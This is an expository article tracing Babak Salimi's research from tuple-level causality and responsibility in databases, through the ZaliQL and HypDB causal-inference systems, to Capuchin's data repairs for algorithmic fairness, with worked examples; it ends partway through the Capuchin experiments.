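# Babak Salimi's research career, from causality in databases to data science at UC San Diego

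## Doctoral research at Carleton University, to 2016: why a database gives an answer

Babak Salimi is a computer scientist at UC San Diego's Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute who works on data management, causal inference and algorithmic fairness. According to his own page, he completed a doctorate under Leopoldo Bertossi at Carleton University in Ottawa in 2016, then worked with Dan Suciu as a postdoctoral researcher in the University of Washington's database group before moving to San Diego. He studied causes in all three periods, but "cause" has a narrower meaning in the doctoral papers than in most of the later ones.

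### Databases, and two senses of "cause"

A relational database stores facts in tables, and each row of a table is called a tuple. For example, the tuple Author(John, TODS) might record that an author named John has published in the journal TODS. A query is a question put to the database. Some queries return a list, and others, called Boolean queries, return only yes or no. The doctoral papers deal mostly with conjunctive queries, which match combinations of tuples to a given pattern.

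An integrity constraint is a rule that the data should obey, such as that no employee has two salaries. Real databases often break such rules. A repair is a minimally changed version of the database that satisfies the rule. Most of what follows concerns denial constraints, which forbid certain combinations of tuples. Adding tuples cannot fix a violation of a denial constraint, so a repair here is what remains after deleting just enough tuples to break up every forbidden combination. There are usually several ways to do this, each giving a different repair. Marcelo Arenas, Bertossi and Jan Chomicki introduced repairs in 1999, along with consistent answers, which are answers that are the same in every repair.

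In *Causes for Query Answers from Databases*, Bertossi and Salimi (2016) contrast the general claim that smoking causes cancer with the claim that Joe's smoking is a cause of Joe's cancer. The general claim is about how cancer rates in a population would change if people smoked more or less. The claim about Joe is one of actual causation, which concerns what a single outcome depended on.

Salimi's work after the doctorate relies on the vocabulary of research on population effects. A causal graph is a diagram without cycles whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects, such as from smoking to lung cancer. A confounder is a variable that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, and so distorts the apparent relationship between them. If older people smoke more and also get more cancer for other reasons, part of the gap in cancer rates between smokers and non-smokers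 is due to age. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable X to a value x from outside. The cancer rate under do(smoking = no) is the rate there would be if nobody smoked, which may differ from the rate among non-smokers. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if they carry no information about each other once the third is known. Stained fingers are associated with lung cancer, but a doctor who already knows how much a patient smokes learns nothing more about the patient's cancer risk from the stains.

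In the doctoral problem, the outcome is one answer to one query, and the candidate causes are the tuples in the database. The problem involves none of the machinery described above.

### Actual causes and responsibility

People who query data often get results they did not expect. UMass's project page *Causality in Databases* describes a reader whose newsfeed suddenly contains more than ten items about volcanoes, and a smartphone that uses several sensors to infer its owner's current activity and gets it wrong, leaving somebody to work out which sensor was at fault. Database researchers had mostly approached such cases through provenance, a record of the tuples from which an answer derives. That record can be long, and provenance alone does not rank its entries.

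The ranking came from work on causation in artificial intelligence. *Query-Answer Causality in Databases* (Salimi and Bertossi, 2015) recounts that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl formalized actual causation in 2001, and that Hana Chockler and Halpern added a numerical measure, responsibility, in 2004. Around 2010, Alexandra Meliou, Wolfgang Gatterbauer, Suciu and others applied both ideas to databases. Salimi adopted their definitions in his doctoral research. Salimi and Bertossi (2015) presented the central paper, *From Causes for Database Queries to Repairs and Model-Based Diagnosis and Back*, at the International Conference on Database Theory, and Bertossi and Salimi (2017) published an extended version in *Theory of Computing Systems*.

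The definitions rest on deleting tuples and seeing whether the answer survives. Take a database D and a Boolean query Q that is true in D. The user first divides the tuples into endogenous ones, which may count as causes, and exogenous ones, which stay fixed as background. Then, for an endogenous tuple t:

- t is a *counterfactual cause* if Q is true in D but false once t alone is gone.
- t is an *actual cause* if there is a set Γ of other endogenous tuples, possibly empty, such that Q is still true after the deletion of Γ and becomes false after the further deletion of t. Γ is then a *contingency set* for t.
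- The *responsibility* of t is 1/(1 + |Γ|), where |Γ| is the size of the smallest contingency set for t. A tuple that is not an actual cause has responsibility 0.

The contingency set Γ is needed when two combinations of tuples each make the query true but share no tuples. No single deletion then changes the answer, so a test limited to single deletions would find no cause. Deleting Γ first breaks one combination, so deleting a tuple from the other makes the query false.

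Bertossi and Salimi illustrate the definitions with six tuples, all endogenous: R(a4, a3), R(a2, a1), R(a3, a3), S(a4), S(a2) and S(a3). The query is whether there are some x and y with S(x), R(x, y) and S(y), where x and y may be the same. Suppose S(x) means that x works in the accounts department, and R(x, y) means that x approved an expense claim from y. The query then asks whether anyone in accounts approved a claim from someone in accounts. The answer is yes, although an auditor might have expected no.

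Two combinations of tuples produce the yes answer. The first is S(a4), R(a4, a3) and S(a3), where employee a4 approved a claim from a3 and both work in accounts. The second is S(a3) and R(a3, a3), where a3 approved their own claim. The tuple R(a2, a1) is part of neither combination because a1 does not appear in the table S.

S(a3) belongs to both combinations, so deleting it alone turns the answer to no. Its smallest contingency set is therefore empty, and its responsibility is 1. Deleting R(a4, a3) alone doesn't change the answer, because the self-approval R(a3, a3) remains. If R(a3, a3) is deleted first, the answer is still yes but now depends on R(a4, a3), which makes R(a4, a3) an actual cause with a contingency set of size one and a responsibility of 1/2. S(a4) has a responsibility of 1/2 for the same reason. So does R(a3, a3), whose contingency set can contain either R(a4, a3) or S(a4).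 S(a2) and R(a2, a1) have a responsibility of 0.

Which tuples count as causes depends on how the user divides them. In another of their examples, a query links John to the topic XML because he has published in two journals that have each carried a paper on XML. Two tuples from the author table and two from the journal table are causes, each with responsibility 1/2. If the user trusts the journal table and declares it exogenous, only the two author tuples remain causes. A tuple's responsibility depends only on how many companions it has, not on how likely it is to be wrong. The journal version of the central paper partly addresses this by letting users state which of two tuples they would prefer as the cause.

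Critics found cases in which the Halpern–Pearl definition of causality gives unintuitive results, and Halpern later revised it. Bertossi and Salimi accept the criticism for some more complex settings but argue that it does not apply to databases, where each variable records only whether a tuple is present. They say the revised definition yields the same causes in databases as the old one.

### Repairs and diagnosis

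The central paper's main idea is that searching for causes can be recast as searching for repairs. Negating the example query gives a denial constraint, which requires that no x and y satisfy S(x), R(x, y) and S(y). The database violates this constraint exactly because the query is true, and it has three repairs.

| Repair | Tuples deleted | Tuples kept |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | S(a3) | R(a4, a3), R(a2, a1), R(a3, a3), S(a4), S(a2) |
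| D2 | R(a4, a3), R(a3, a3) | R(a2, a1), S(a4), S(a2), S(a3) |
| D3 | R(a3, a3), S(a4) | R(a4, a3), R(a2, a1), S(a2), S(a3) |

The middle column contains only the four actual causes. A cause's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest deletion in that column that includes it, which is 1 for S(a3) and 1/2 for the other three.

This holds in general. Suppose a repair deletes a set of tuples Λ that includes t. Because the deletion is minimal, restoring t would bring the violation back. The query is therefore still true after everything in Λ except t is deleted, and false once t is deleted too. By definition, t is then an actual cause, with the rest of Λ as the contingency set. Conversely, an actual cause and a minimal contingency set together always form a minimal deletion, which leaves a repair. To cover databases with several constraints, Bertossi and Salimi extended the treatment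 of causes to unions of conjunctive queries, one for each constraint. When every tuple is endogenous, a tuple therefore survives in all repairs exactly when it is not an actual cause of any violation. Salimi returned to repairs in 2019 to correct training data for machine-learning models.

The paper connects both notions to an older one, model-based diagnosis. In Raymond Reiter's 1987 version, an engineer has a logical description of how a device behaves if every component works, and an observation that contradicts it. For example, an OR gate with inputs 0 and 1 might output 0. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components that, if assumed faulty, removes the contradiction. Bertossi and Salimi treat the database as the device and its endogenous tuples as the components. The query is expected to be false but is observed to be true.

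Reiter's method first collects the conflict sets, the minimal groups of components that cannot all be working. In the accounts example, these are the two combinations found above, {S(a4), R(a4, a3), S(a3)} and {S(a3), R(a3, a3)}. The method then finds the minimal hitting sets, which contain at least one member of every conflict set. Here, the three minimal hitting sets are the three deletions in the table.

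### How hard responsibility is to compute

These translations matter because computer scientists had already studied repairs and hitting sets at length, while little was known about causes in databases. Finding the causes is easy, since Meliou and colleagues had shown that it takes polynomial time for a fixed conjunctive query, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of tuples. The method lists the minimal combinations of tuples that make the query true, removes the exogenous tuples from each, and discards any set that contains a smaller one. Every tuple in the remaining sets is a cause.

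Responsibility is harder to compute because it requires finding the smallest contingency set, and there can be very many candidates. If one tuple must be removed from each of n pairs, there are 2ⁿ ways to choose. Meliou and colleagues had proved that for some queries it is NP-hard to decide whether a tuple's responsibility exceeds a given bound. No polynomial-time method is known for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists. Bertossi and Salimi proved that for every conjunctive query the problem is in NP, which means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Their proof uses the fact that a set Γ is a minimal contingency set for t exactly when removing Γ and t from the database leaves a repair. Others had already shown how to check repairs under denial constraints in polynomial time. Together with the earlier hardness result, this proof makes the decision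 problem NP-complete.

The hitting-set view also leads to a more encouraging result. The combinations to be hit never contain more tuples than the query has conditions, which is three in the example, and good algorithms already existed for hitting-set problems with such a limit. Bertossi and Salimi use one to show that the responsibility problem is fixed-parameter tractable. The time needed to test whether a tuple's responsibility exceeds 1/k can grow very fast with k and the size of the query, but only polynomially with the size of the database. High responsibilities therefore take less time to detect than low ones, which suits someone who wants to know which few tuples to inspect first. The paper gives proofs and small worked examples but no measurements on real databases, so it is unclear how the algorithms would run in practice.

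### Abduction, view updates and integrity constraints

Three further papers extended the same approach. The workshop paper by Salimi and Bertossi connects causes to abduction, the search for hypotheses that would entail an observation. Actual causes are the tuples that occur in at least one minimal explanation of the answer, and counterfactual causes are those that occur in all of them. This connection extends the theory to Datalog, a query language that allows recursion and can be used to check, for instance, whether any path leads from one point of a network to another. For Datalog queries, even deciding whether a tuple is a cause becomes NP-complete.

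The same paper deals with view updates. A view is a table that a query computes from other tables, and the problem is to choose which underlying tuples to delete so that an unwanted entry disappears from the view. Bertossi and Salimi use a view of who can open which file, where users get access through groups. Removing Joe from one group revokes his access to file f1 without affecting any other access. Tom's access to f3 can't be revoked without side effects, because removing him from the group also takes away his access to another file, and withdrawing f3 from the group takes away John's access to it. A smallest set of tuples whose deletion removes an entry always consists of a most responsible cause and one of its smallest contingency sets. Deciding whether an entry can be removed while leaving every other entry in place is NP-complete.

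Integrity constraints can also remove causes. Salimi and Bertossi (2016) explored this in a conference paper that they later expanded. In the longer version's example, a query returns staff who teach in their own department. John is an answer because one tuple places him in Computing and two record courses he teaches there. Without constraints, all three tuples are causes. The paper then adds a rule that everyone on a department's list teaches at least one course in it, and requires every hypothetical database to obey that rule. Deleting both course tuples while John stays on the list would break the rule, so the department tuple is the only cause left. This seems right, because under the rule the query amounts to reading the department list. But with constraints of a more general type, deciding whether a tuple is a cause of an answer to a conjunctive query becomes NP-complete, whereas it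 takes polynomial time without constraints.

Salimi collected this research in a 2016 thesis on data and knowledge management, which the Mathematics Genealogy Project lists under a title beginning *Query-Answer Causality in Databases and its Connections with Reverse Reasoning Tasks*. Reverse reasoning tasks, such as diagnosis, abduction and view updates, work back from an output to the input behind it. Bertossi, the thesis adviser, co-wrote all the papers described here. He brought the theory of repairs to the project, and had discussed causality with Meliou during a visit to the University of Washington in 2011. He has continued to work on the subject, and published a retrospective, *From Database Repairs to Causality in Databases and Beyond*, in 2023. By 2016 researchers had begun to question whether responsibility captures what people mean by a tuple's contribution to an answer. Salimi,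 by then at Washington, joined Bertossi, Suciu and Guy Van den Broeck in proposing a different measure, the causal effect of a tuple.

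## University of Washington, 2016 to 2018: causal effects in database queries

By June 2016, Salimi had joined the database group of Suciu, who had also worked on probabilistic databases, in which each tuple is present only with some probability. Salimi's first paper at the University of Washington applies that idea to the causes of single query answers. He then turned to effects across a population, such as how much thunderstorms delay flights, with two systems, ZaliQL and HypDB.

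### The causal effect of a tuple

Responsibility depends only on the size of a tuple's smallest contingency set, so it can hide large differences between tuples. In *Quantifying Causal Effects on Query Answering in Databases*, Salimi, Bertossi and colleagues (2016) give the example of a network with three separate paths from a to b, of one, two and three links. The query asks whether any path exists. A link becomes decisive only after the other two paths are broken, so all six links have a responsibility of 1/3. Yet the direct link seems to contribute more than a link that needs two others to complete its path.

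The paper proposes causal effect instead. Suppose that each endogenous tuple is present with probability 1/2, independently of the others, while exogenous tuples are always present. The causal effect of a tuple t on a query Q is then

P(Q is true | do(t is present)) − P(Q is true | do(t is absent)).

In the accounts example from the doctoral papers, the answer is yes if S(a3) is present together with either R(a3, a3) or both S(a4) and R(a4, a3). With S(a3) forced in, the probability of a yes is 1/2 for the self-approval R(a3, a3), plus 1/2 × 1/4 for the cases where only the other pair is complete, which makes 5/8. With S(a3) forced out, it is 0. The same calculation for each cause gives:

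| Tuple | P(yes) if present | P(yes) if absent | Causal effect | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(a3) | 5/8 | 0 | 5/8 | 1 |
| R(a3, a3) | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| S(a4) | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| R(a4, a3) | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

The last three tuples have equal responsibility. Causal effect ranks the self-approval above the other two because it needs only S(a3) to make the answer yes, while each of the others needs two other tuples. In the network example, the direct link has a causal effect of about 0.66, each link of the two-step path 0.22 and each link of the three-step path 0.09.

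For monotone queries, whose answers never disappear when tuples are added, Salimi and colleagues show that a tuple has a positive causal effect exactly when it is an actual cause. The new measure therefore identifies the same causes but ranks them differently. It also applies to queries with negation and to sums and averages. For example, if a query checks whether a column's sum exceeds 500, a tuple with −100 in that column has a negative effect.

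Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* that causal effect equals the Banzhaf power index, an older measure from game theory. The index treats the tuples as players and averages the difference a player makes over all possible coalitions of the others. Causal effect is the same average because setting every probability to 1/2 makes all coalitions equally likely.

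Livshits and colleagues favor a related measure, the Shapley value, which is the average difference a player makes on joining when players are added one at a time in random order. In the accounts example, the Shapley values are 7/12, 1/4, 1/12 and 1/12, in the same order as the causal effects. They add up to 1, the value of a yes answer, so they are easier to read as shares of an answer than the causal effects, which add up to 5/4. Both measures are hard to compute exactly for many queries, but they can be estimated by sampling.

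Azúa and Bertossi (2025), in *Causality-Based Scores Alignment in Explainable Data Management*, note that responsibility sometimes gives a more intuitive result than causal effect, and they identify the conjunctive queries for which the two measures always rank tuples compatibly. Even so, *Shapley Revisited* (2025) describes causal effect as the most popular score of its family after the Shapley value. Azúa and Bertossi (2025), in *The Causal-Effect Score in Data Management*, extend it to arbitrary probabilities so that it can account for sources that differ in reliability. They also point out that this causality runs from a query's input to its output inside a computer and does not model causes in the outside world.

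### ZaliQL: matching inside a database

ZaliQL deals with causes in the outside world. *ZaliQL* (Salimi and Suciu, 2016) describes the system in detail, and Salimi, Corey Cole, Dan Ports and colleagues (2017) presented it in a short paper at VLDB, a leading database conference. ZaliQL's name refers to al-Ghazali, a medieval Persian philosopher who wrote on causation.

The running example is the effect of weather on flight delays. Low air pressure predicts delays because it accompanies bad weather, but it does not cause them. Thunder is a more plausible cause, but simply comparing flights with and without thunder is misleading, because thunder is most common in summer, when airports are also busiest. Statisticians describe the problem in terms of two potential outcomes for each flight, its delay with thunder and its delay without it. The records contain only one of them.

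In matching, the analyst compares flights with thunder, the treated group, with untreated flights that had the same airport and carrier and similar traffic and temperature. To estimate the effect of thunder, the analyst calculates the difference in average delay within each group of similar flights, then averages these differences, weighting each by the size of its group. This works only if the matched attributes include enough of the confounders.

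Requiring flights to match exactly left only 7 snow flights and 8 others from a sample of about 215,000 flights, 464 of them in snow. ZaliQL mainly uses coarsened exact matching, an existing method that divides each numerical attribute into ranges and treats flights in the same ranges as alike. This method kept 340 snow flights and 2,284 others, and reduced the average difference in visibility between the two groups from 12.8 km to 0.3 km. A standard package for the statistical language R selected the same numbers of flights, with the same remaining differences.

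Coarsened matching also suits SQL, the standard language for querying databases, so the data never has to leave the database. One expression assigns each value to a range, a GROUP BY clause collects the flights that fall in the same ranges, and a filter drops any group that lacks either treated or untreated flights. Nearest-neighbor matching, which pairs each treated flight with the most similar untreated ones, has to compare every treated flight with every untreated one, and did not scale to large tables.

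Salimi and Suciu also found ways to avoid unnecessary work. Weather and flights are in separate tables. If a group of weather readings has only thundery or only thunder-free cases, joining the tables won't add the missing cases, so ZaliQL can discard the group before the join. Thunder and low visibility share many confounders, so ZaliQL can do part of the matching once for both.

The full data comprised 105 million flights from 2000 to 2015 and 35 million weather observations. Preparing the database cut the time needed to match flights for several kinds of weather by about a factor of ten, and ZaliQL ran much faster than the R packages, which could not handle the full data. Salimi and Suciu report no test on billions of records, although they write of scaling to that size. At five major airports, more than 75% of the treated flights found a match. The estimated effects agreed with published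 accounts of what delays flights there, such as snow at Houston's main airport, which is rare but very disruptive.

ZaliQL left the analyst the hard step of deciding which attributes to match on. Salimi and Suciu did this by drawing a causal graph by hand and using an existing tool to find a sufficient set.

### HypDB and Simpson's paradox

HypDB tries to identify those attributes from the data. Salimi, Johannes Gehrke of Microsoft, and Suciu designed it for analysts who compare groups with simple queries, such as one for the average delay by carrier (*Bias in OLAP Queries*, 2018). OLAP, or online analytical processing, is the database term for this kind of summary. Their demonstration of the system, written with Cole and Peter Li, won the Best Demonstration Paper Award at VLDB in 2018, according to Salimi's own list, *Publications*.

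In the paper's example, a company wants to choose between American Airlines and United Airlines for travel from four airports. American has a lower average delay across all four airports combined, but a higher average delay at each one. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the combined data reverses within every subgroup. American has more flights from airports with few delays, while United has more flights from Rochester, which has many delays.

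Invented figures for two airports show how this can happen:

| Carrier | Delayed at quiet airport | Delayed at busy airport | Delayed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 90 of 900 (10%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) |
| United | 5 of 100 (5%) | 315 of 900 (35%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) |

United's rate of late flights is five percentage points lower than American's at both airports but 19 points higher overall. The airport is a confounder because it influences both which carrier operates a flight and how likely the flight is to be late. A fair comparison uses the same mix of airports for both carriers. Each airport has half of all flights, so American's adjusted rate is the average of 10% and 40%, or 25%, and United's is 20%.

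### How HypDB corrects a query

HypDB must first identify which attributes to adjust for. Judea Pearl had shown that adjusting for the treatment's parents, its direct causes in the causal graph, is enough. But analysts rarely have such a graph, and learning the whole graph from data is too slow for interactive use. The graph might also have to be relearned for each query, because queries select different subpopulations.

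HypDB therefore searches only for the parents of the treatment, which in the example is the carrier. It starts from the treatment's Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables that makes the treatment conditionally independent of all the others. The boundary consists of the treatment's parents, its children (direct effects) and its children's other parents. The carrier's boundary contains only 5 of the 101 attributes in the flight data.

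HypDB identifies the treatment's parents by looking for a pattern produced by two causes of the same effect. In a simulated medical dataset, peer pressure and anxiety both lead to smoking. They are unrelated overall but become associated once smoking is known, since a smoker who faces no peer pressure is more likely to be anxious. HypDB searches the boundary for pairs of variables that are independent, possibly given some others, but become dependent once the treatment is also known. Both may be parents of the treatment, but another parent of one of its children can show the same pattern. A second pass removes such cases by discarding any variable that is independent of the treatment given some subset of the boundary.

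HypDB next tests the original query for bias. The query is unbiased if the attributes to adjust for have the same distribution in every group it compares. HypDB measures departures from this with mutual information, which is zero when two variables are independent. The mutual information between carrier and airport was 0.25, and the probability of getting a value that high by chance was below 0.001. The usual way to calculate such a probability is to shuffle the data many times and count how often the shuffled data gives a value at least as high. In a speed comparison, one such test took hours even on the smallest dataset. HypDB instead generates random tables of counts with the same totals as the original data, which took less than a second.

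HypDB then ranks the attributes by their share of the bias. Salimi and colleagues call this share "responsibility", but it is unrelated to the responsibility of a tuple. In the example, the airport ranks first, followed by the year. The formula reduces to the strength of each attribute's association with the treatment, so an attribute can rank high even if it hardly affects the outcome. A second, more detailed ranking takes the outcome into account. Its top entry for the airport is the combination of Rochester, United and a delayed flight.

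Finally, HypDB rewrites the query using the adjustment formula. For a treatment T with values t₁ and t₀, an outcome Y and confounders Z, the average effect is

Σ_z [E(Y | T = t₁, Z = z) − E(Y | T = t₀, Z = z)] × P(Z = z).

The rewritten query groups rows with the same values of Z into blocks, averages the outcome for each carrier within each block, and weights the blocks by their share of the data. This gives the total effect. A similar rewriting estimates the direct effect, which leaves out influence that passes through intermediate variables such as the destination. United did slightly better on the total effect, but the direct effects did not differ significantly.

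### What HypDB found in real data

To see how often simple queries give misleading results, Salimi and colleagues generated 1,000 random queries on 50 million flight records, each comparing two carriers. They then adjusted each comparison for airport, month, day and day of the week. More than 10% of the queries that had shown a significant difference no longer did, and in 20% of cases the adjustment reversed the trend.

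They also examined graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for the fall of 1973, a well-known case of apparent discrimination against women. In their data of 4,428 applicants, 46% of the men were admitted, and the rate for women was much lower. HypDB identified the department as the source of the bias, because women had applied more often than men to departments with low admission rates. Once the rewritten query gave both sexes the same mix of departments, the estimated admission rates were 32% for women and 27% for men. Peter Bickel and colleagues had reached the same explanation in 1975, so the case mainly shows that HypDB could recover a known result automatically. Salimi and colleagues warn against a causal reading because the data did not include applicants' qualifications. In his 2019 work on justifiable fairness, Salimi took up the separate question of whether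 it is acceptable for gender to influence admission through the choice of department.

Researchers often used the Adult dataset, which contains 48,842 US census records, to study gender discrimination, because 30% of the men in it have incomes above $50,000 but only 11% of the women. After HypDB adjusted for the total effect, the figures were 25% and 23%. Marital status accounted for 58% of the bias and education for 13%, and the detailed ranking linked high incomes to married men. Salimi and colleagues traced this to the income column, which they say reports adjusted gross income from tax forms. For couples who file jointly, that can be the income of the whole household. The data also includes more married men than married women. They concluded that nobody should use the dataset to investigate gender discrimination. HypDB had only pointed to marital status, and finding the flaw required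 knowing how the income was recorded. The small adjusted gap isn't evidence of equal pay either, because it is based on the same income column.

A third dataset contained nearly a million records of online prices at the retailer Staples, where people with lower incomes saw higher prices. HypDB found no direct effect of income. Staples charged more to customers who lived far from competitors' stores, and these customers tended to have lower incomes.

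Detecting bias took 65 seconds on the Adult data, 20 seconds on a set of about 44,000 flights and 5 seconds or less on the other datasets. Explaining the bias and correcting it each took less than a second. Salimi and colleagues also tested their method for finding a variable's parents on more than 100 artificial datasets with known causal graphs. For variables with at least two parents, it was more accurate than every established method they tried. They acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair, because the established methods are designed to learn the whole graph.

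### When the correction fails

The correction is valid only if the data includes all the parents of the treatment. Suppose American scheduled more of its flights at times of day when delays are common, and the data did not record departure times. Adjusting for the airport would leave part of the bias, and a reader could not detect it from the result.

The formula also requires each block to contain both treated and untreated cases, a condition called overlap. If only United serves an airport, the data cannot show how American would perform there. HypDB drops such blocks, as ZaliQL does, so its estimate applies only to the flights that remain.

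Finding the parents requires two further assumptions. The first is that the treatment has at least two parents with no arrow between them, because otherwise the pattern that identifies parents does not appear. When there is only one parent, HypDB adjusts for everything in the Markov boundary except the outcome. That may include effects of the treatment, which can distort the estimate. The second assumption, called faithfulness, is that independence in the data reflects the absence of a causal link. It fails if, for example, a cause raises an outcome by one route and lowers it by another, and the two effects cancel exactly.

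The independence tests can also give wrong results. Salimi and colleagues argue that a rewritten query is more trustworthy when it shows no effect than when it still shows one, because a null result means the chosen attributes fully account for the original difference. This reasoning is sound for direct effects, but it can fail for total effects if the tests misidentify a mediator as a confounder, since adjusting for a mediator can hide a real effect.

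## University of Washington, 2019 to 2020: fairness as a problem of repairing data

HypDB traced the gender gap in Berkeley's 1973 admissions to the departments that men and women chose, but adjusting a query does not determine whether gender may properly influence admission through that choice. In 2019, Salimi and Suciu worked with Luke Rodriguez and Bill Howe of the University of Washington's Information School to design Capuchin, a system that lets the user specify which routes of influence are acceptable. Capuchin then changes the training data so that a machine-learning model does not learn to rely on the other routes. According to *Publications*, the Capuchin paper won the Best Paper Award at SIGMOD, a leading database conference, and an article by Salimi, Howe and Suciu in the journal SIGMOD Record, *Database Repair Meets Algorithmic Fairness*, won a Research Highlight Award in 2020.

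### How fairness measures can mislead

A classifier learns from labeled past cases to predict a label, such as "admit" or "reject". If past decisions discriminated, the classifier can learn to do the same. Deleting a protected attribute such as race or gender from the training data does not prevent this, because other attributes may reveal it. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an experimental Amazon system that scored job applicants and favored men. Amazon made the system gender-blind but had no guarantee that it would not discriminate in other ways, and abandoned the project in 2017.

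Most measures of fairness compare statistics between groups, and they can contradict each other. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (Salimi, Howe and Suciu, 2019) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS had wrongly flagged 44.9% of the African-American defendants who did not reoffend, but 23.5% of the white ones. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend regardless of race. Alexandra Chouldechova later proved that a score cannot in general meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates.

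A measure can also miss discrimination altogether. In an invented case that Salimi and colleagues call College I, department A admits 80% of its male applicants and 20% of its female applicants, and department B does the reverse. With 100 applicants of each gender, the figures could be:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department A | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Department B | 16 of 80 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
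| Whole college | 32 of 100 (32%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

The college satisfies demographic parity because it admits men and women at equal rates. Yet both departments discriminate by selecting on hobbies, which in this example are a perfect stand-in for gender.

Comparing men's and women's admission rates within each department would reveal the unfairness at College I, but it wrongly indicates unfairness at College II. Both departments at College II admit every qualified applicant and no one else, and half of each gender is qualified. Of the 100 women, 50 apply to department A, where 40 are qualified, and 50 apply to B, where 10 are qualified. Of the 100 men, 10 apply to A, where all are qualified, and 90 apply to B, where 40 are qualified. Women therefore have a lower admission rate than men in both departments (80% against 100% at A, and 20% against 44% at B), although neither department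 considers gender.

Causal definitions can distinguish such cases, but the earlier ones were hard to apply. Matt Kusner and colleagues had proposed counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same decision with a different protected attribute. Analysts cannot check this directly from data, because they never observe the same person with both values of the attribute. Other definitions required a complete causal model, which analysts seldom have.

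### K-fairness and justifiable fairness

Salimi and colleagues define fairness through interventions on groups instead. Let S be the protected attribute, O the classifier's output and K any set of other attributes. The classifier is K-fair if, for every setting k of those attributes and every output o,

P(O = o | do(S = 0), do(K = k)) = P(O = o | do(S = 1), do(K = k)).

In words, changing the protected attribute makes no difference while the attributes in K stay fixed. If K is empty, College I passes, because its admission rate is 32% for either gender. If K contains the department, College I fails, because in department A the two sides of the equation are 80% and 20%. College II passes that test. Half of the men and half of the women are qualified, so if everyone were assigned to department A, the college would admit half of each. Its recorded rates were unequal because of who chose to apply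 where, and the intervention overrides that choice.

A classifier is interventionally fair if it is K-fair for every K. This requirement is too strict for a case like Berkeley, where gender influenced admission through the choice of department. The user therefore names a set A of admissible attributes, through which the protected attribute may influence the outcome. A classifier is justifiably fair if it is K-fair for every K that contains all of A. This holds if every directed path in the causal graph from the protected attribute to the outcome passes through an admissible attribute.

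This is still a guarantee about groups. Suppose half of all applicants have an unrecorded trait, and a college admits the women and rejects the men among them, but does the opposite for everyone else. Every applicant's result then depends on gender, but the average admission rates are equal, so the college passes. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that interventional fairness is the strongest notion of fairness that can be tested with data.

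### Turning fairness into a rule about data

The definition refers to a causal graph, but Capuchin works without one. Salimi and colleagues prove that a classifier is justifiably fair if it predicts the training label well and the label is conditionally independent, in the training data, of the protected and inadmissible attributes given the admissible ones.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. College II is justifiably fair with the department as the only admissible attribute, but its data violates the condition because qualifications still predict admission within a department. Capuchin would leave the data unchanged only if the data included qualifications and the user marked them as admissible.

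Capuchin keeps all the columns of a dataset and changes which rows occur and how often. Training a classifier only on the admissible attributes is a simpler way to make it fair, but this discards information that could improve its predictions and doesn't help an organization that has to release the full dataset.

To do this, it translates the independence condition into a multivalued dependency, a type of integrity constraint that database researchers already knew. Let Z be the admissible attributes, Y the label and X everything else. Among tuples with the same Z, every value of X that occurs must occur with every value of Y that occurs. For example, if (x₁, y₁, z) and (x₂, y₂, z) are in the table, (x₁, y₂, z) must be there too. Adding or deleting a tuple can fix a violation of this dependency, whereas adding tuples cannot fix a violation of the denial constraints in Salimi's doctoral papers.

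The paper's small example has four distinct tuples: (a, a, c), (a, b, c), (b, a, c) and (b, b, d). The tuple (b, b, c) is missing, so the table breaks the rule. Adding it would fix the table, and so would deleting (b, a, c). But training data usually contains repeated rows, and independence depends on how often each one occurs. Capuchin therefore numbers the copies of each row in an extra column and applies the dependency to X together with that number. The example then changes as follows:

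| X | Y | Z | Copies before | Copies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | c | 3 | 2 |
| a | b | c | 2 | 2 |
| b | a | c | 2 | 1 |
| b | b | c | 0 | 1 |
| b | b | d | 1 | 1 |

Before the repair, among rows with Z = c, the label Y was b in two of the five rows with X = a and in neither of the two rows with X = b. The repair deletes two rows and adds one, after which Y is b in half of the rows for each value of X, so X no longer helps to predict Y. Deleting both copies of (a, b, c) would satisfy the rule with only two changes, but it would remove every case of Y = b from the rows with Z = c. The number of changed rows is therefore an imperfect measure of how much a repair distorts the data.

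### Three ways to find a repair

One method uses weighted MaxSAT, a standard problem in which a solver must satisfy every "hard" logical condition and as many "soft" ones as possible. The candidate tuples are only those that combine an X and a Y already found with the same Z. Each candidate gets a variable that is true if the tuple belongs to the repaired table. The hard conditions enforce the dependency by requiring that if two given tuples are in the table, a particular third one is too. The soft conditions favor keeping each original tuple and leaving out each new one.

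The second method, matrix factorization, makes a grid of counts for each value of Z, with the values of X down the side and those of Y across the top. Each cell holds the number of data rows with that combination of values. X and Y are independent within that group exactly when every row of the grid is a multiple of the same row. The algorithm looks for a nearby grid with this property. In the example, the grid rows for Z = c are (3, 2) and (2, 0) before the repair and (2, 2) and (1, 1) after it.

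Independent coupling is a quicker version of the same idea. It replaces each count with its row total times its column total, divided by the size of the group.

### Tests on Adult and COMPAS

Salimi and colleagues tested Capuchin on the Adult census data and on ProPublica's much smaller COMPAS dataset, with about 7,000 rows. They split each dataset into five parts for cross-validation, repaired only the training data, and measured accuracy and fairness on unrepaired test data. They trained a regression model, a random forest and a small neural network.

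Their main fairness measure, the ratio of observational discrimination, compares the odds of a positive prediction for the two groups among people with the same relevant admissible attributes. A ratio of 1 means no sign of discrimination. The overall figure pools these ratios, so opposite biases can cancel out. In College I, the ratio is 16 in department A and 1/16 in department B, so the pooled ratio is 1. The tests also included demographic parity and several measures of error rates.

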